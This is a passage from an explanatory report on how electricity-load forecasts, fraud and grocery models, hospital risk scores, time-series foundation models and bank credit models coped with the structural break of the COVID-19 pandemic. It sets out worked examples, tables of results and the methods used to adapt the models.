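Chen and colleagues found the same bias in published forecasts for a selection of April days. California's forecasts were 5.39% too high in 2020, compared with 1.28% a year earlier. Germany's were 2.49% too high in 2020 and 3.51% too low in 2019, so the average error changed direction but did not grow.

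### Correcting the coefficients every day

Obst and colleagues kept the shape of each effect in the French model and gave it a multiplier that could change over time. They updated the multipliers with a Kalman filter, a method from the 1960s that treats them as drifting by small random steps. With a single multiplier θ on the old model's forecast f, each day has four steps:

1. Prediction: θ × f
2. Error: actual load − prediction
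3. Gain: K = P·f / (P·f² + σ²)
4. Correction: new θ = θ + K × error, and new P = P − K·f·P + Q

P is the variance of the current estimate of θ, σ² is the variance of ordinary noise in the load, and Q is the variance of the daily drift in θ.

Suppose the old model forecasts 60 gigawatts, θ is 1, P is 0.0004 and σ² is 1.44. The actual load is 54, so the error is −6. The gain is 0.024/2.88, or about 0.0083, which lowers θ to 0.95. If the old model gives 60 again the next day, the new forecast is 57, halfway between the old model's 60 and the previous day's load of 54, because uncertainty about θ and ordinary noise contributed equally to the variance of the forecast.

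If Q is zero, P shrinks with every observation and so do the corrections. The second correction closes a third of the remaining gap, and after 3,000 days (about the length of the French data) a correction closes roughly 1/3,000 of it. A positive Q keeps the filter responsive. The analyst can also raise Q for one day at the start of a lockdown. If that raises P to 0.0036, the first correction closes 90% of the gap and the next forecast is 54.6.

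Correcting quickly makes forecasts worse when the change does not last. If the load of 54 gigawatts came from a one-day strike and demand returns to 60, the first filter's next forecast is 3 gigawatts too low and the more responsive filter's is 5.4 too low. Exponential smoothing, which the tourism forecasters used, has the same trade-off, but it adjusts a level and a seasonal pattern, while the Kalman filter can adjust the effects of temperature, weekday and recent load separately.

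The table gives average percentage errors for France. The last three methods appear in the sections below.

| Method | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAM | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Kalman filter, Q = 0 | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| Kalman filter with drift | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Drift, plus a break at lockdown | 1.26 | 2.73 | 1.62 |
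| Changes copied from Italy | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Weighted combination | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

As expected from the arithmetic, the filter without drift barely helped. Adding drift and a break cut the error in the first month by more than 40%, but it was still about twice its normal size. Choosing the date of the break took little hindsight, since everyone knew when the lockdown began, although Obst and colleagues set it a day before the official start because behaviour had already changed. All the figures are somewhat optimistic, because the models used observed temperatures, whereas a real forecaster has only a weather forecast.

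A second method, fine-tuning, started from the old coefficients and moved them all slightly towards values that fitted the lockdown data. It did nearly as well as the filter with a break, at 2.78% and 1.80%. Only the coefficients on recent load moved much, perhaps partly because fine-tuning moves coefficients fastest when their inputs are large numbers, as load in megawatts is. The Monday coefficient fell furthest, because the old model had learned that demand jumps after a Sunday.

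Two of the researchers behind the French study later modelled another city's demand, and in that model the temperature effect changed much faster than the others. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) suggests that in a lockdown an operator could correct the weekly pattern by hand and leave the temperature effect alone. That is a sensible first guess, but it may fail where the temperature effect is changing too.

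### Borrowing from other places

A filter can correct for an error only after it has appeared in the forecasts. Italy's lockdown started on 9 March, a week before France's, so Obst and colleagues used Italian data to adjust the French model. They fine-tuned an Italian model on data from 28 February onwards, multiplied the changes in its coefficients by the ratio of French to Italian consumption, and added the results to the French coefficients.

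On the first two days of the French lockdown, the typical error was 1,984 megawatts with the Italian changes, 2,674 with the Kalman filter and break, and 3,005 with the original model. Two days is a tiny sample, but there was not yet any French lockdown data to train the other methods on. Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and by the second period the Italian changes had made the forecasts about twice as bad as the original model's. Fine-tuning the model with the Italian changes on French data as it arrived prevented this and brought the error in that period down to 1.72%.

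Chen and colleagues used data from several places at once and added a new input, the Google and Apple indices of how much people moved around. They trained neural networks for twelve regions in the US and Europe and tested them on the first half of May 2020. The last column averages the twelve regions' percentage errors.

| Network | Training data | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2018–2019 | 11.4 |
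| Retrained | 15 February to 30 April 2020 | 11.3 |
| Retrained with mobility data | Same dates | 5.4 |
| Mobility data, trained jointly with similar regions | Same dates | 3.1 |

Simply retraining on recent data greatly reduced the error in France and Seattle but increased it in seven of the twelve regions, including Boston, where it rose from 6.6% to 15.3%. The training data covered only eleven weeks, which is very little for a large network, and ran from an ordinary February into a lockdown. Adding mobility data for the same training dates more than halved the average error, because the network could then distinguish ordinary conditions from lockdown. The joint version used the same first layers for all regions and separate final layers for each. Because regions closed and reopened at different times, their combined data covered a wider range of conditions than any one region's data.

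The gain over real operators' forecasts was probably smaller, because the original network that stood in for them received no updates or manual corrections after 2019. In a separate test, *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) added a simple linear correction based on mobility to existing load models and cut their errors by about 25–40%. Mobility also worked better than electricity prices or confirmed COVID cases, likely partly because it measures what people do, whereas case counts reflect only one of the influences on their behaviour.

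Nobody published mobility forecasts, so Chen and colleagues had to use today's movement to predict tomorrow's load. This works poorly on the day a lockdown starts or ends. Google has since stopped publishing its mobility reports, so an operator would need another source in a future lockdown.

### Weights that follow recent accuracy

A forecaster can combine several adaptive models and let their weights change over time. Obst and colleagues used an algorithm that gives a model more weight if it would have improved past combined forecasts. They combined twelve forecasts, including one that treated every day as a Saturday.

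The Saturday forecast on its own had an error of 6.09% in the first month, but including it lowered the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%, because the Saturday forecast was too low while most of the others were too high. For example, if the load is 55, forecasts of 57 and 51 with weights of two thirds and one third combine to give exactly 55. From mid-April, when the other models had adapted, including the Saturday forecast raised the combination's error slightly, from 1.44% to 1.49%.

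Averaging forecasts built on opposite assumptions had worked badly for Australian arrivals, but it worked for electricity demand because the algorithm could use each day's new errors to shift the weights before a wrong assumption did much harm.

### A competition on post-COVID demand

The French results came from researchers testing their own methods on data they already had. Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues ran a competition that was closer to real operation on IEEE DataPort, an engineering institute's data platform, and described it in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (2022). They supplied hourly load and weather data for an unnamed metropolitan area, starting in March 2017. For each of the 30 days from 18 January to 16 February 2021, entrants had to forecast hourly demand using data up to 8 a.m. the day before. They received the latest figures before making the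 next forecast. The rules banned outside data, so nobody could use mobility or lockdown indices.

Twenty teams finished the competition. The winners' forecasts had an average error of 10.8 megawatts, about 1% of the area's average load, according to the leaderboard on Farrokhabadi's competition page, *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*. The second and third teams had average errors of 11.8 and 11.9 megawatts. A benchmark that repeated demand from the latest complete day of the same type (weekday, Saturday or Sunday) had an average error of 15.5 megawatts, and only nine teams beat it by more than chance could explain.

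The winners were two of the researchers behind the French study. De Vilmarest and Goude (2021), in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, published the errors of their individual models, in megawatts:

| How the model adapts | Linear regression | GAM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients fixed in January 2020 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Kalman filter, Q = 0 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 22.9 |
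| Q = 0, with a break on 1 March 2020 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Drift tuned on data before 2020 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| Drift tuned on 2020 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Drift re-estimated continually | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |

A break had greatly helped the French GAM, but here a break without drift raised the GAM's error from 17.0 to 28.4. The filter had to relearn its multipliers from the months after the break, which included both lockdown and recovery, and without drift it could not give the lockdown data less weight. A break with drift gave an error of 14.3.

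The best setting was a fairly fast drift tuned on 2020, although de Vilmarest and Goude note that it had not been the best on earlier data. A model should adapt faster when demand is changing faster, and the pace of change varies. Their method in the last row, VIKING, therefore estimates Q and σ² along with the multipliers. It performed almost as well as the best setting without anyone choosing a speed in advance, but they improved it after the competition, so its figures are not purely from real-time forecasting.

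Ziel (2021) took third place with the method in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, which trains each type of model on eight lengths of history, from 28 to 1,123 days. Models trained on short histories adapt quickly to new habits, while the long histories contain several winters. For 1 February 2021, Ziel combined five models with histories of between about three months and three years. In the preceding test period, the combination's error was about 10% lower than the best single model's.

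The winners also made their forecasts slightly worse by repeatedly changing their combination of models by hand during the 30 days. On 8 February they switched to a single model because it had been by far the best in the previous week, and a day later they switched back. If they had left their first procedure alone, their error would have been 10.51 megawatts instead of 10.84, or about 3% lower. "We should have trusted the aggregation's robustness," they wrote. They had reacted to differences between models that a week of data was too short to establish.

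The competition provides less evidence about how models perform during the shock itself, because by January 2021 the entrants had ten months of pandemic data. Farrokhabadi and colleagues caution that the methods might not work well in another sudden event. The test month also seems to have been easy to forecast. An autoregression with coefficients fixed in January 2020 had an error of 27.0 megawatts in the following two months, before the lockdown, and 14.6 megawatts in the competition.

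*Forecasting time series with constraints* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same basic design, multiplying each effect by a factor that changes smoothly over time. The alternative is to reset a model only when a test detects a break. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) tried this on hour-ahead forecasts of electricity load around a March 2020 lockdown. The method reset near the start of the lockdown but not again, so it adapted less to the later data.

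### What operators do with the 2020–21 data now

An adaptive model that has learned lockdown habits must later adjust back. PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, tried to stop its near-term forecasting algorithm from learning from the pandemic, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Staff Ponder Pandemic Effect on Load Forecast*. This protects forecasts for normal conditions but gives up the kind of improvement that adaptation brought in France.

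The long-term forecasts that operators use to plan power stations and transmission lines are now based on data that include the pandemic. *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2026) gives an estimation period of January 2016 to August 2025. New England's grid operator trains its models on nine to ten years of history, and *Overview of the Long-Term Load Forecast Methodology* (Rojo, 2025) describes no special treatment of 2020 or 2021. In Texas, *Long-term Load Forecast for 2025* (Lamb and Morris, 2025) lists a correction to past load for Winter Storm Uri, the February 2021 freeze, but none for COVID-19.

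Keeping the pandemic data is less risky in a model of electricity demand than in a model of employment. In France, the original model's typical error in the first month of lockdown was 2.7 times its earlier size, so in a least-squares fit that month counts about as much as seven ordinary months, a modest influence in a ten-year sample. RTO Insider's *ISO-NE* reported that New England's demand in June and early July 2020 was already consistent with that year's long-term forecast.

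*Base Load Modeling Update & Preliminary Results* (Black, 2024) tested New England's new method by training it on data from 2004–2012 and estimating daily peaks for 2013–2023. The average error was 2.5% in summer and 2.6% in winter, including the pandemic years. However, the models used actual weather and long-term trends in electricity use rather than forecasts of them. The test covered only summer and winter days, so it does not measure how accurate the method would have been in spring 2020.

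A marker for the lockdown period is still useful where lockdown changed demand more drastically. *Electricity Consumption Forecasting* (2026) added one to its training data for educational institutions so that the models would not treat the low consumption of closed buildings as normal.

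## Machine-learning systems trained on pre-pandemic behaviour

Banks, shops and hospitals use many models that judge individual cases by patterns in thousands or millions of earlier ones. In March 2020 the cases changed, and the outcomes that would have exposed the models' errors often arrived late. A bank that screens card payments for fraud may not learn that it missed one for weeks, until a customer spots a strange item on a statement. Grid operators, by contrast, know the actual load within a day, so they soon notice a bad forecast.

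### How a fraud alarm fails

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 card payments a day, including 2,000 online orders on cards normally used in shops. Thieves use stolen card numbers online, so 80 of these orders are fraudulent, compared with 20 of the other 98,000 payments. The bank's model has learned both rates, 4% and 0.02%, and staff check every payment with an estimated risk above 1%. Then a lockdown closes the shops, and honest customers start to order online.

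| Online orders by shop customers | Before | In lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Orders per day | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Frauds among them | 80 | 80 |
| True fraud rate | 4% | 0.4% |
| Model's estimate | 4% | 4% |
| False alarms | 1,920 | 19,920 |

False alarms rise tenfold because the same input now indicates a tenth of the risk. This is an example of concept drift. The model still flags the same 80 frauds, so a bank that tracked only the share of frauds it caught would not notice the problem.

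Retraining would lower the model's estimate to the correct 0.4%, but this is below the bank's 1% threshold, so staff would stop checking these orders and miss all 80 frauds. The bank chose that threshold when there were few enough risky payments for staff to check, and it has to set the threshold again when that number changes.

Some customers also move outside the range of the training data. If nobody used to place more than ten online orders a month, the data contain no evidence about a customer who places forty, and the model's score for that customer could be badly wrong. A linear model adds the same amount to the risk score for each extra order, so it may put the probability of fraud close to 100%. A model built from decision trees, which sort cases by yes-or-no questions such as "more than eight orders?", gives forty orders the same score as nine.

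### Reports from shops and banks

In May 2020, MIT Technology Review reported that systems for tasks from managing inventory to recommending online content were no longer working as they should. The World Economic Forum (2020) repeated the report and advised that people who understood the context of each system should check how the crisis had affected it. Pressman (2020), in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*, described the same problem in software that recommends products to online shoppers. These accounts are good evidence that companies had problems, but judging how large the problems were requires measurements from before and after.

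Customers of Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, order through an app, and its workers collect the goods from ordinary stores, so a model has to estimate whether each item will be on the shelf. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that from mid-March the company's measure of how many items its workers found fell from 93% to 61%. In an interview in Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, the company's chief technology officer put the drop in ordered items found at nearly 30%.

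The fall in these figures may overstate how much the model deteriorated. When shelves are half empty, workers will find fewer items even if the model is as good as before at distinguishing items likely to be found from unlikely ones.

Instacart used a chain of other models to predict demand, estimate how many orders its workers could handle and send workers to stores. These models failed too, as queues outside the stores and frequent changes in opening hours disrupted the whole chain while orders grew to six times the previous year's number.

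The best evidence for banks is a Bank of England survey from August 2020. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports answers from 17 British and nine foreign banks, which together held about 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35% of the banks, or about nine, said the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse. Six insurers also replied, but Bholat and colleagues left them out because they were too few to represent the industry.

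The survey covers most of the industry by assets, but it counts affected banks without measuring the size of their models' errors. A bank whose model for sorting customer enquiries had become slightly worse would count as much as a bank whose main credit model had failed. The answers distinguished only small effects from large ones, and Bholat and colleagues warn that the answers do not show what the effects meant for a bank's business. They think the likely cause was large movements in the economy, such as rising unemployment and postponed mortgage payments, which also forced banks to recalibrate traditional models. Half the banks thought machine learning had become more important to them, and none thought it had become less important.

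### More alarms in fewer beds

Hospitals provide better measurements because they record both the model's output and what later happened to the patient. One widely used American system, the Epic Sepsis Model, warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, the University of Michigan switched off the model's alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

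In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted sepsis alerts in four hospital groups, including Michigan's, with at most one alert per patient per day. They aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Week beginning | Patients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
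| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert more than doubled, partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and so had fewer relatively healthy patients. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the share would still have risen to 14% by the third week, because hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The rest of the rise came from 410 additional alerts a day, an increase of 43%.

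Wong and colleagues measured the burden of the alerts on staff. They did not test whether the alerts were right, so the study does not show whether the model had become less accurate. Many COVID-19 patients were extremely ill, and some of the extra alerts may have correctly warned of danger. But hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, and even a correct alert takes up a nurse's time.

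A change in the number of bad outcomes can easily make a model look as if it is failing. One example is a risk score used across the US Veterans Health Administration, which estimates each patient's chance of being hospitalised or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the score for over 5 million veterans each December. Among the riskiest tenth, 18.3% of the December 2016 group had one of these outcomes, compared with 14.3% of the December 2020 group, which added about 18,288 false positives.

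Over the same period, the share of all patients with such an outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Because the high-risk group is always a tenth of the patients, this fall alone would have reduced the group's rate from 18.3% to about 14.5%. The group still included about 48% of the patients who were later hospitalised or died, so the score ranked patients about as well as before. But being in the top tenth now meant a lower risk, which matters because the agency uses that group in its measures of the quality of care.

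The pandemic also explains less of the fall in precision than the dates suggest. Kolla and colleagues found no significant deterioration between the scores of 2016 and 2018. But precision had already fallen to 15.7% for the scores of December 2019, whose outcome period ended in March 2020, when COVID-19 was only beginning to affect American hospitals. The later fall from 15.7% to 14.3%, which is easier to attribute to the pandemic, accounts for 7,122 of the extra false positives.

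In Munich, a model's ability to rank patients by risk does seem to have worsened. Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues trained 269 models on data from 102,666 surgical patients from 2014 to 2019 to predict who would die in hospital (*Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, 2024). The first score below is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. The second is higher when more of the patients with high estimated risks die, and random guessing would score about 0.01.

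| Test data | Ranking score | Precision-recall score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases held back from 2014–2019 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| January–March 2020 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| April–May 2020 | 0.87 | 0.07 |

The share of patients who died stayed at about 1%, so the explanation for the veterans' score does not apply here. The mix of patients had changed, and so had the values of the most important inputs, including age and blood tests. However, only 22 patients died in the April–May sample, and all 269 models had to predict the same 22 deaths. Comparing the models' scores before and during the pandemic gives very small p-values, but these are calculated as if each model were independent evidence, so they exaggerate the certainty. The models had also done unusually well in early 2020, so the precision-recall score fell by more than two-thirds from its January–March level but by less than half from its level on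 the held-back cases.

### Models that held up

Some models worked about as well in the pandemic as before. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues tracked a model that detects 14 conditions in chest X-rays at three hospital sites near Toronto (*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, 2024). Its average ranking score barely changed during the first wave, although a statistical test detected a shift in the images.

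During the pandemic, fewer people walked in to a British emergency department, the average patient was older, and doctors admitted a larger share. A model that predicted who would be admitted lost only a little accuracy, according to *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, and the loss was not statistically detectable in the first few weeks. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* (2026) tested a model that predicted lung cancer deaths on later patients from the COVID-19 era. Its predicted risks still matched the actual death rates without adjustment. Within a year, 1.9% of patients in the lowest tenth of predicted risk had died, compared with 81.8% in the highest tenth.

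A plausible reason is that these models depend heavily on how disease affects the body, which a lockdown does not change, while a grocery model depends on habits and stock. The Munich results suggest that this does not guarantee stable performance. A stable average can also hide a failure, since a model with a fixed list of conditions may classify a new disease as normal, and its score on the old conditions would not reveal the mistake.

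### Monitoring, retraining and overriding

The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) calls for more continuous monitoring instead of tests at a single point in time. A firm can monitor a model's inputs and outputs immediately, but it can check accuracy only after the outcomes are known. In the fraud example, the bank would see ten times as many alarms on the first day of lockdown, long before it knew which were false.

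Monitoring the inputs can miss a change or flag a harmless one. In the Toronto X-rays, the test detected the first wave late, and the change had barely affected accuracy. Kore and colleagues also artificially altered the mix of patients. With 4,000 images, their most sensitive test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18–35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when that increase reached 30%. With 500 images, it never detected an increase in male patients. A small clinic might need months to collect enough images to trigger a warning.

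Firms that buy their models from outside suppliers may also know too little about how a model works to notice or explain a fault. Bholat and colleagues add that several banks using the same supplier's model could all go wrong at the same time.

Firms that know their model is failing usually retrain it on recent data. Instacart's model had used 30 days of reports from its workers, and the company cut this to a week and in some cases three days. It also updated the predictions every hour. By June 2020 its measure had recovered to about 85%, still below the earlier 93%. Vanian describes this as a choice between the volume of data and its freshness.

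Suppose workers report four times a day whether a store has an item in stock, and its availability falls from 90% to 40%. Three days later, the average over the past 30 days is still 85%. The average over the past three days is about 40%, but it comes from only 12 reports, so its 95% margin of error is about 28 percentage points, compared with 6 for the 30-day average. A real model can reduce this noise by learning from similar items and stores, but it still has less data when the window is short.

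A window that spans several phases of the pandemic has the opposite fault. In TechTarget's *Ensuring predictive model accuracy in the age of COVID-19*, Michael Berthold, head of the software company KNIME, warned that a year of data mixing normal life, lockdown and reopening would produce "the worst of all three models". The bank in the invented example would make this mistake if it retrained on equal numbers of ordinary and lockdown days. It would estimate the fraud rate for the new online orders at 160 out of 22,000, or 0.7%, nearly twice the lockdown rate and less than a fifth of the ordinary one.

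The Munich team tried to make their models robust in advance by giving recent cases more weight, training only on the last seven months of 2019, or putting the numerical inputs on a common scale. None of these methods prevented the deterioration, which is unsurprising because even the most recent cases of 2019 contained no information about April 2020.

Retraining models after the data changed improved their predictions. *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* found that forecasts of emergency admissions still beat a six-week rolling average once the models were trained on data from after the outbreak and allowed for changes in how long admission took. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the use in seven Toronto hospitals of a model that predicts deaths over the next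 two weeks. Retraining the model whenever a test detected a change gave better predictions than retraining it at fixed intervals or leaving it alone.

The best version in Toronto used the latest 60 days of data. But Subasri and colleagues appear to have chosen that setting by its results over the same period, which would make the method look better than it is. When they trained the model for longer at each update, it lost older patterns and fitted the newest cases too closely. They also warn of feedback loops. If doctors act on a warning and save the patient, the next round of training data will include a patient with alarming symptoms who survived, and the model may learn that the symptoms are harmless.

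Manual intervention is faster than retraining because it needs no new data. The University of Michigan stopped the flood of sepsis alerts by switching them off, although this also stopped any correct ones. Instacart used a less drastic method. According to a later company account, its models react slowly to a sudden change because they need many observations, so staff adjust the threshold for offering an item while the models catch up. They can do this separately for each retailer, place or type of product. A threshold that is too high hides goods that are on the shelf, and one that is too low leaves customers with missing items. Someone also has to notice when the models have recovered and move the threshold back.

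### Models that have already seen the pandemic

Time-series foundation models, which are newer, have the reverse problem. They are large neural networks trained on a huge collection of series, from electricity use to web traffic, and can forecast a new series without further training. Most appeared in 2023 or later, so their training data include 2020 and the years that followed.

This makes it hard to tell how well they would have coped with the break. The August 2026 version of *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* compares six of these models with a VAR, a factor model and other methods on 120 monthly US series. For 1985–2019, the three best foundation models were about as accurate as the VAR and the factor model, but more likely to produce an occasional absurd forecast. For 2020–2022, the foundation models did relatively better.

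These models had an unfair advantage, however. The listed training data for at least three of them, including Salesforce's Moirai, contains many of the test series. A model forecasting from April 2020 in this test may therefore have been trained on the actual figures for May. Removing those series would not fully eliminate the advantage, because thousands of others, such as sales and transport data, also contain the collapse and the quick rebound.

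The researchers could not retrain the foundation models on older data, so they gave the econometric models the same hindsight. They estimated the VAR and the factor model on all the data up to December 2022 and repeated the forecasts for 1985–2019. Both models then beat a simple autoregression for most series and clearly beat Moirai and Google's TimesFM, which they had only roughly matched before.

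Hindsight therefore mattered more than the type of model. The experiment includes no forecasts after 2019, so it cannot show how much hindsight helped during the pandemic. But it undermines the paper's suggestion that the foundation models' better results since COVID-19 point to an advantage in handling structural breaks. The same doubt applies to newer versions. Amazon's Chronos-2 had the lowest typical error of the models in a further comparison. Its error one month ahead was 5.5% below the autoregression's, compared with 3.5% below for the factor model. That test also ended in 2019, years before Chronos-2 was trained.

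Including the pandemic in the training data could also harm forecasts. A model trained on thousands of series in which a collapse reversed within months might predict an equally fast recovery from an ordinary recession, after which unemployment usually takes years to fall. Better accuracy scores for 2020–2022 would not reveal this problem.

Forecasting figures that nobody has published yet is one way to keep the answers out of a model's training data. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* tested four language models with web search this way for six months. Every hour, each model estimated sixteen US indicators, such as inflation and payrolls, until the official release. GPT-5, the best of the four, tied with the consensus of professional economists on the overall score. When the models kept estimating after a release, their estimates jumped to the official figure, which shows how misleading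 a test on past data could be.

Re-estimating the scoring weights without data from the early pandemic did not remove that period from the language models, whose training texts discuss it extensively. The six months also included no disruption like that of March 2020, so the results are clear evidence about forecasting in fairly normal times.

A clean test on the pandemic itself would need a foundation model trained only on data from before it. Researchers could also test a model on artificial series generated after its training had finished. With a generator like the one Sprangers and colleagues built, they could add a break at a known date and measure how quickly the model adapts. The result would depend on how closely the artificial breaks resembled real ones, and the pandemic combined several kinds of break at once.

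## Bank risk models: loan defaults and market losses

Unlike the Bank of England survey, studies of two older kinds of bank model have measured the size of the errors. Models of loan losses predicted a surge in defaults in 2020 that did not happen, while models of trading losses greatly underestimated the worst plausible daily loss. Both kinds influence how much capital a bank needs, which is the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses.

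### High unemployment, few defaults

People who lose their jobs often stop repaying their loans. Suppose a lender's default rate has been half the unemployment rate for five years. Then, for two pandemic years, government payments and payment holidays keep borrowers from defaulting.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, % | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 7 |
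| Predicted defaults, % | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Actual defaults, % | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

In year 6 the old equation predicts more than three times the actual defaults. The lender then has to decide what to do with years 6 and 7 when it re-estimates the equation by least squares:

| Treatment of years 6 and 7 | Extra defaults per point of unemployment | Predicted defaults at 10% unemployment |
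|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.50 | 5.0% |
| Included as ordinary years | 0.09 | 3.2% |
| Included with a dummy variable | 0.28 | 4.3% |
| Included with a dummy and their own slope | 0.50 | 5.0% |

If a lender's default model treats the two pandemic years as ordinary, unemployment looks almost harmless, and the lender would be badly prepared for a recession without government support. Adding a dummy variable for those years corrects only part of the bias. It lowers predicted defaults by the same amount in both years, but the lender's default rate was 2% both when unemployment was 13% and when it was 7%. Those two years therefore still reduce the model's estimate of how much unemployment raises defaults in all years.

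US car loans behaved similarly. Fritsch and Prescott (2026), in *Macroeconomic Parameter Instability in Auto Loan Loss Models*, followed 296,388 of them between 2000 and 2025. Their model estimates how likely a loan is to move between four states: up to date, overdue, in default, or closed without default. They fitted it to data up to 2019, then used actual unemployment and house prices to predict defaults in 2020 and 2021. The model still overpredicted total defaults in those years by about one percentage point, or 25%.

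The model's estimated link between unemployment and loan defaults had weakened considerably before the pandemic, and it weakened further after 2020. In 2006, the estimates implied that a one-point rise in unemployment over a year increased the odds of an up-to-date loan defaulting by 16%. The figure was slightly under 10% after the 2007–09 recession and about 3% after 2020. Because these effects compound, a ten-point rise would multiply the odds by about 4.4 with the first estimate, 2.5 with the second and 1.3 with the third.

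Fritsch and Prescott also tried adding a dummy variable for 2020 and 2021. The estimated effect of unemployment still fell, though more slowly and to a slightly higher level. They take this as evidence that the pandemic interventions had persistent effects on defaults. The example of the invented lender suggests another explanation, because with a dummy that shifts only the level of defaults, and not the effect of unemployment, the estimate would fall even if the old relation had fully returned. Each of their estimates also uses all the data since 2000, so the 2025 estimate still includes the 2020 observations. Unemployment has not risen sharply since 2020, so there is little new evidence to outweigh them.

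The researchers concluded that forbearance (payment holidays) did not explain the errors, because predictions for borrowers who never used it were almost identical to those for all borrowers. But the two groups may still have defaulted at different rates, and borrowers who kept paying for their cars may have had help with a mortgage or a student loan.

### Credit scores under forbearance

Payment holidays also changed the data that lenders use to judge applicants. Credit scores, of which FICO is the best known in America, summarise how reliably people have repaid debts. The average FICO score rose from 706 in July 2019 to 711 a year later, according to International Business Times' *Why Are Average Credit Scores Rising When The Economy Is Tanking?*. It reached a record 716 in April 2021, as Leonhardt (2021) reported in *Americans' credit scores hit another high point amid the pandemic*. Over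 the previous decade it had risen by about one point a year, according to Experian data in *Credit Trends*.

*Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* (Goodman, Li and colleagues, 2021) attributes most of the faster rise in credit scores that year to the US relief law of March 2020. The law paused payments on federal student loans and let homeowners with federally backed mortgages pause theirs for up to a year. Lenders had to report paused loans to the credit bureaus as "current", though they could normally have reported them as overdue. Scores rose most among the lowest-scoring borrowers, and recorded arrears fell most for mortgages and student loans, the two types of debt the law covered.

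Some of the improvement in credit scores was probably real, since low-scoring borrowers also used less of their credit card limits. But a clean recent payment record had become weaker evidence that someone could pay. Suppose 8% of borrowers with a score of 600 default, compared with 5% of those with a score of 640. If a payment pause lifts a group from 600 to 640 without improving its finances, a model based on scores will predict a default rate of 5% instead of 8%.

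Lenders seem to have been cautious about the new scores. Goodman and colleagues found that borrowing stayed fairly flat among the groups with the largest score gains, and that fewer of the lowest-scoring applicants got new credit. The reporting rule also creates a problem for developers of later models, because it affected outcomes as well as inputs. A borrower who could not have paid without the pause may appear in the training data as a success.

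### Provisions and manual corrections

Banks set money aside for loans that may go bad. These provisions reduce profits immediately, and banks can release them later if the losses don't occur. The international accounting standard IFRS 9 and its American counterpart, CECL, require banks to provision for expected losses, so a model's forecast of defaults affects reported profits.

If the invented lender has €10 billion in loans and loses half of each one that defaults, it needs provisions of €325 million to cover the forecast default rate of 6.5%. Actual defaults of 2% cost it €100 million, so it releases the other €225 million back into profit. Many real banks also made large provisions in early 2020, then released money from them the following year.

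The Federal Reserve (2020) warned in its June stress-test results that the relation between economic conditions and credit losses could be unusual. Banks could not wait for enough data to estimate a new relation, so many used overlays, which are manual corrections to a model's output. The invented lender might cut its forecast from 6.5% to 4% because of the government payments, or later keep it above the model's figure in case defaults had only been delayed.

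The European Banking Authority (EBA) found in its second monitoring report on IFRS 9 that banks were still using overlays extensively, according to Management Solutions' *EBA monitoring of IFRS 9 implementation*. The EBA and the Bank of England raised concerns about overlays in late 2023, as the trade publication Risk.net reported in *European regulators turn up the heat on IFRS 9 model overlays*. Banks can apply an overlay quickly and use it to account for information that no model includes, but overlays are hard to test against past data because each one usually applies to a single situation.

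In 2023 and again in 2024, the European Central Bank reviewed how 53 large banks used overlays to account for risks missing from their models, according to the Banco de España. By then, those risks also included energy supply, inflation and geopolitics. The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) reports progress and sets out best practices. Folpmers (2024), in *The ECB's Paper on Novel Risks and IFRS 9 Overlays*, called its guidance flawed.

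### Value-at-risk in a crash

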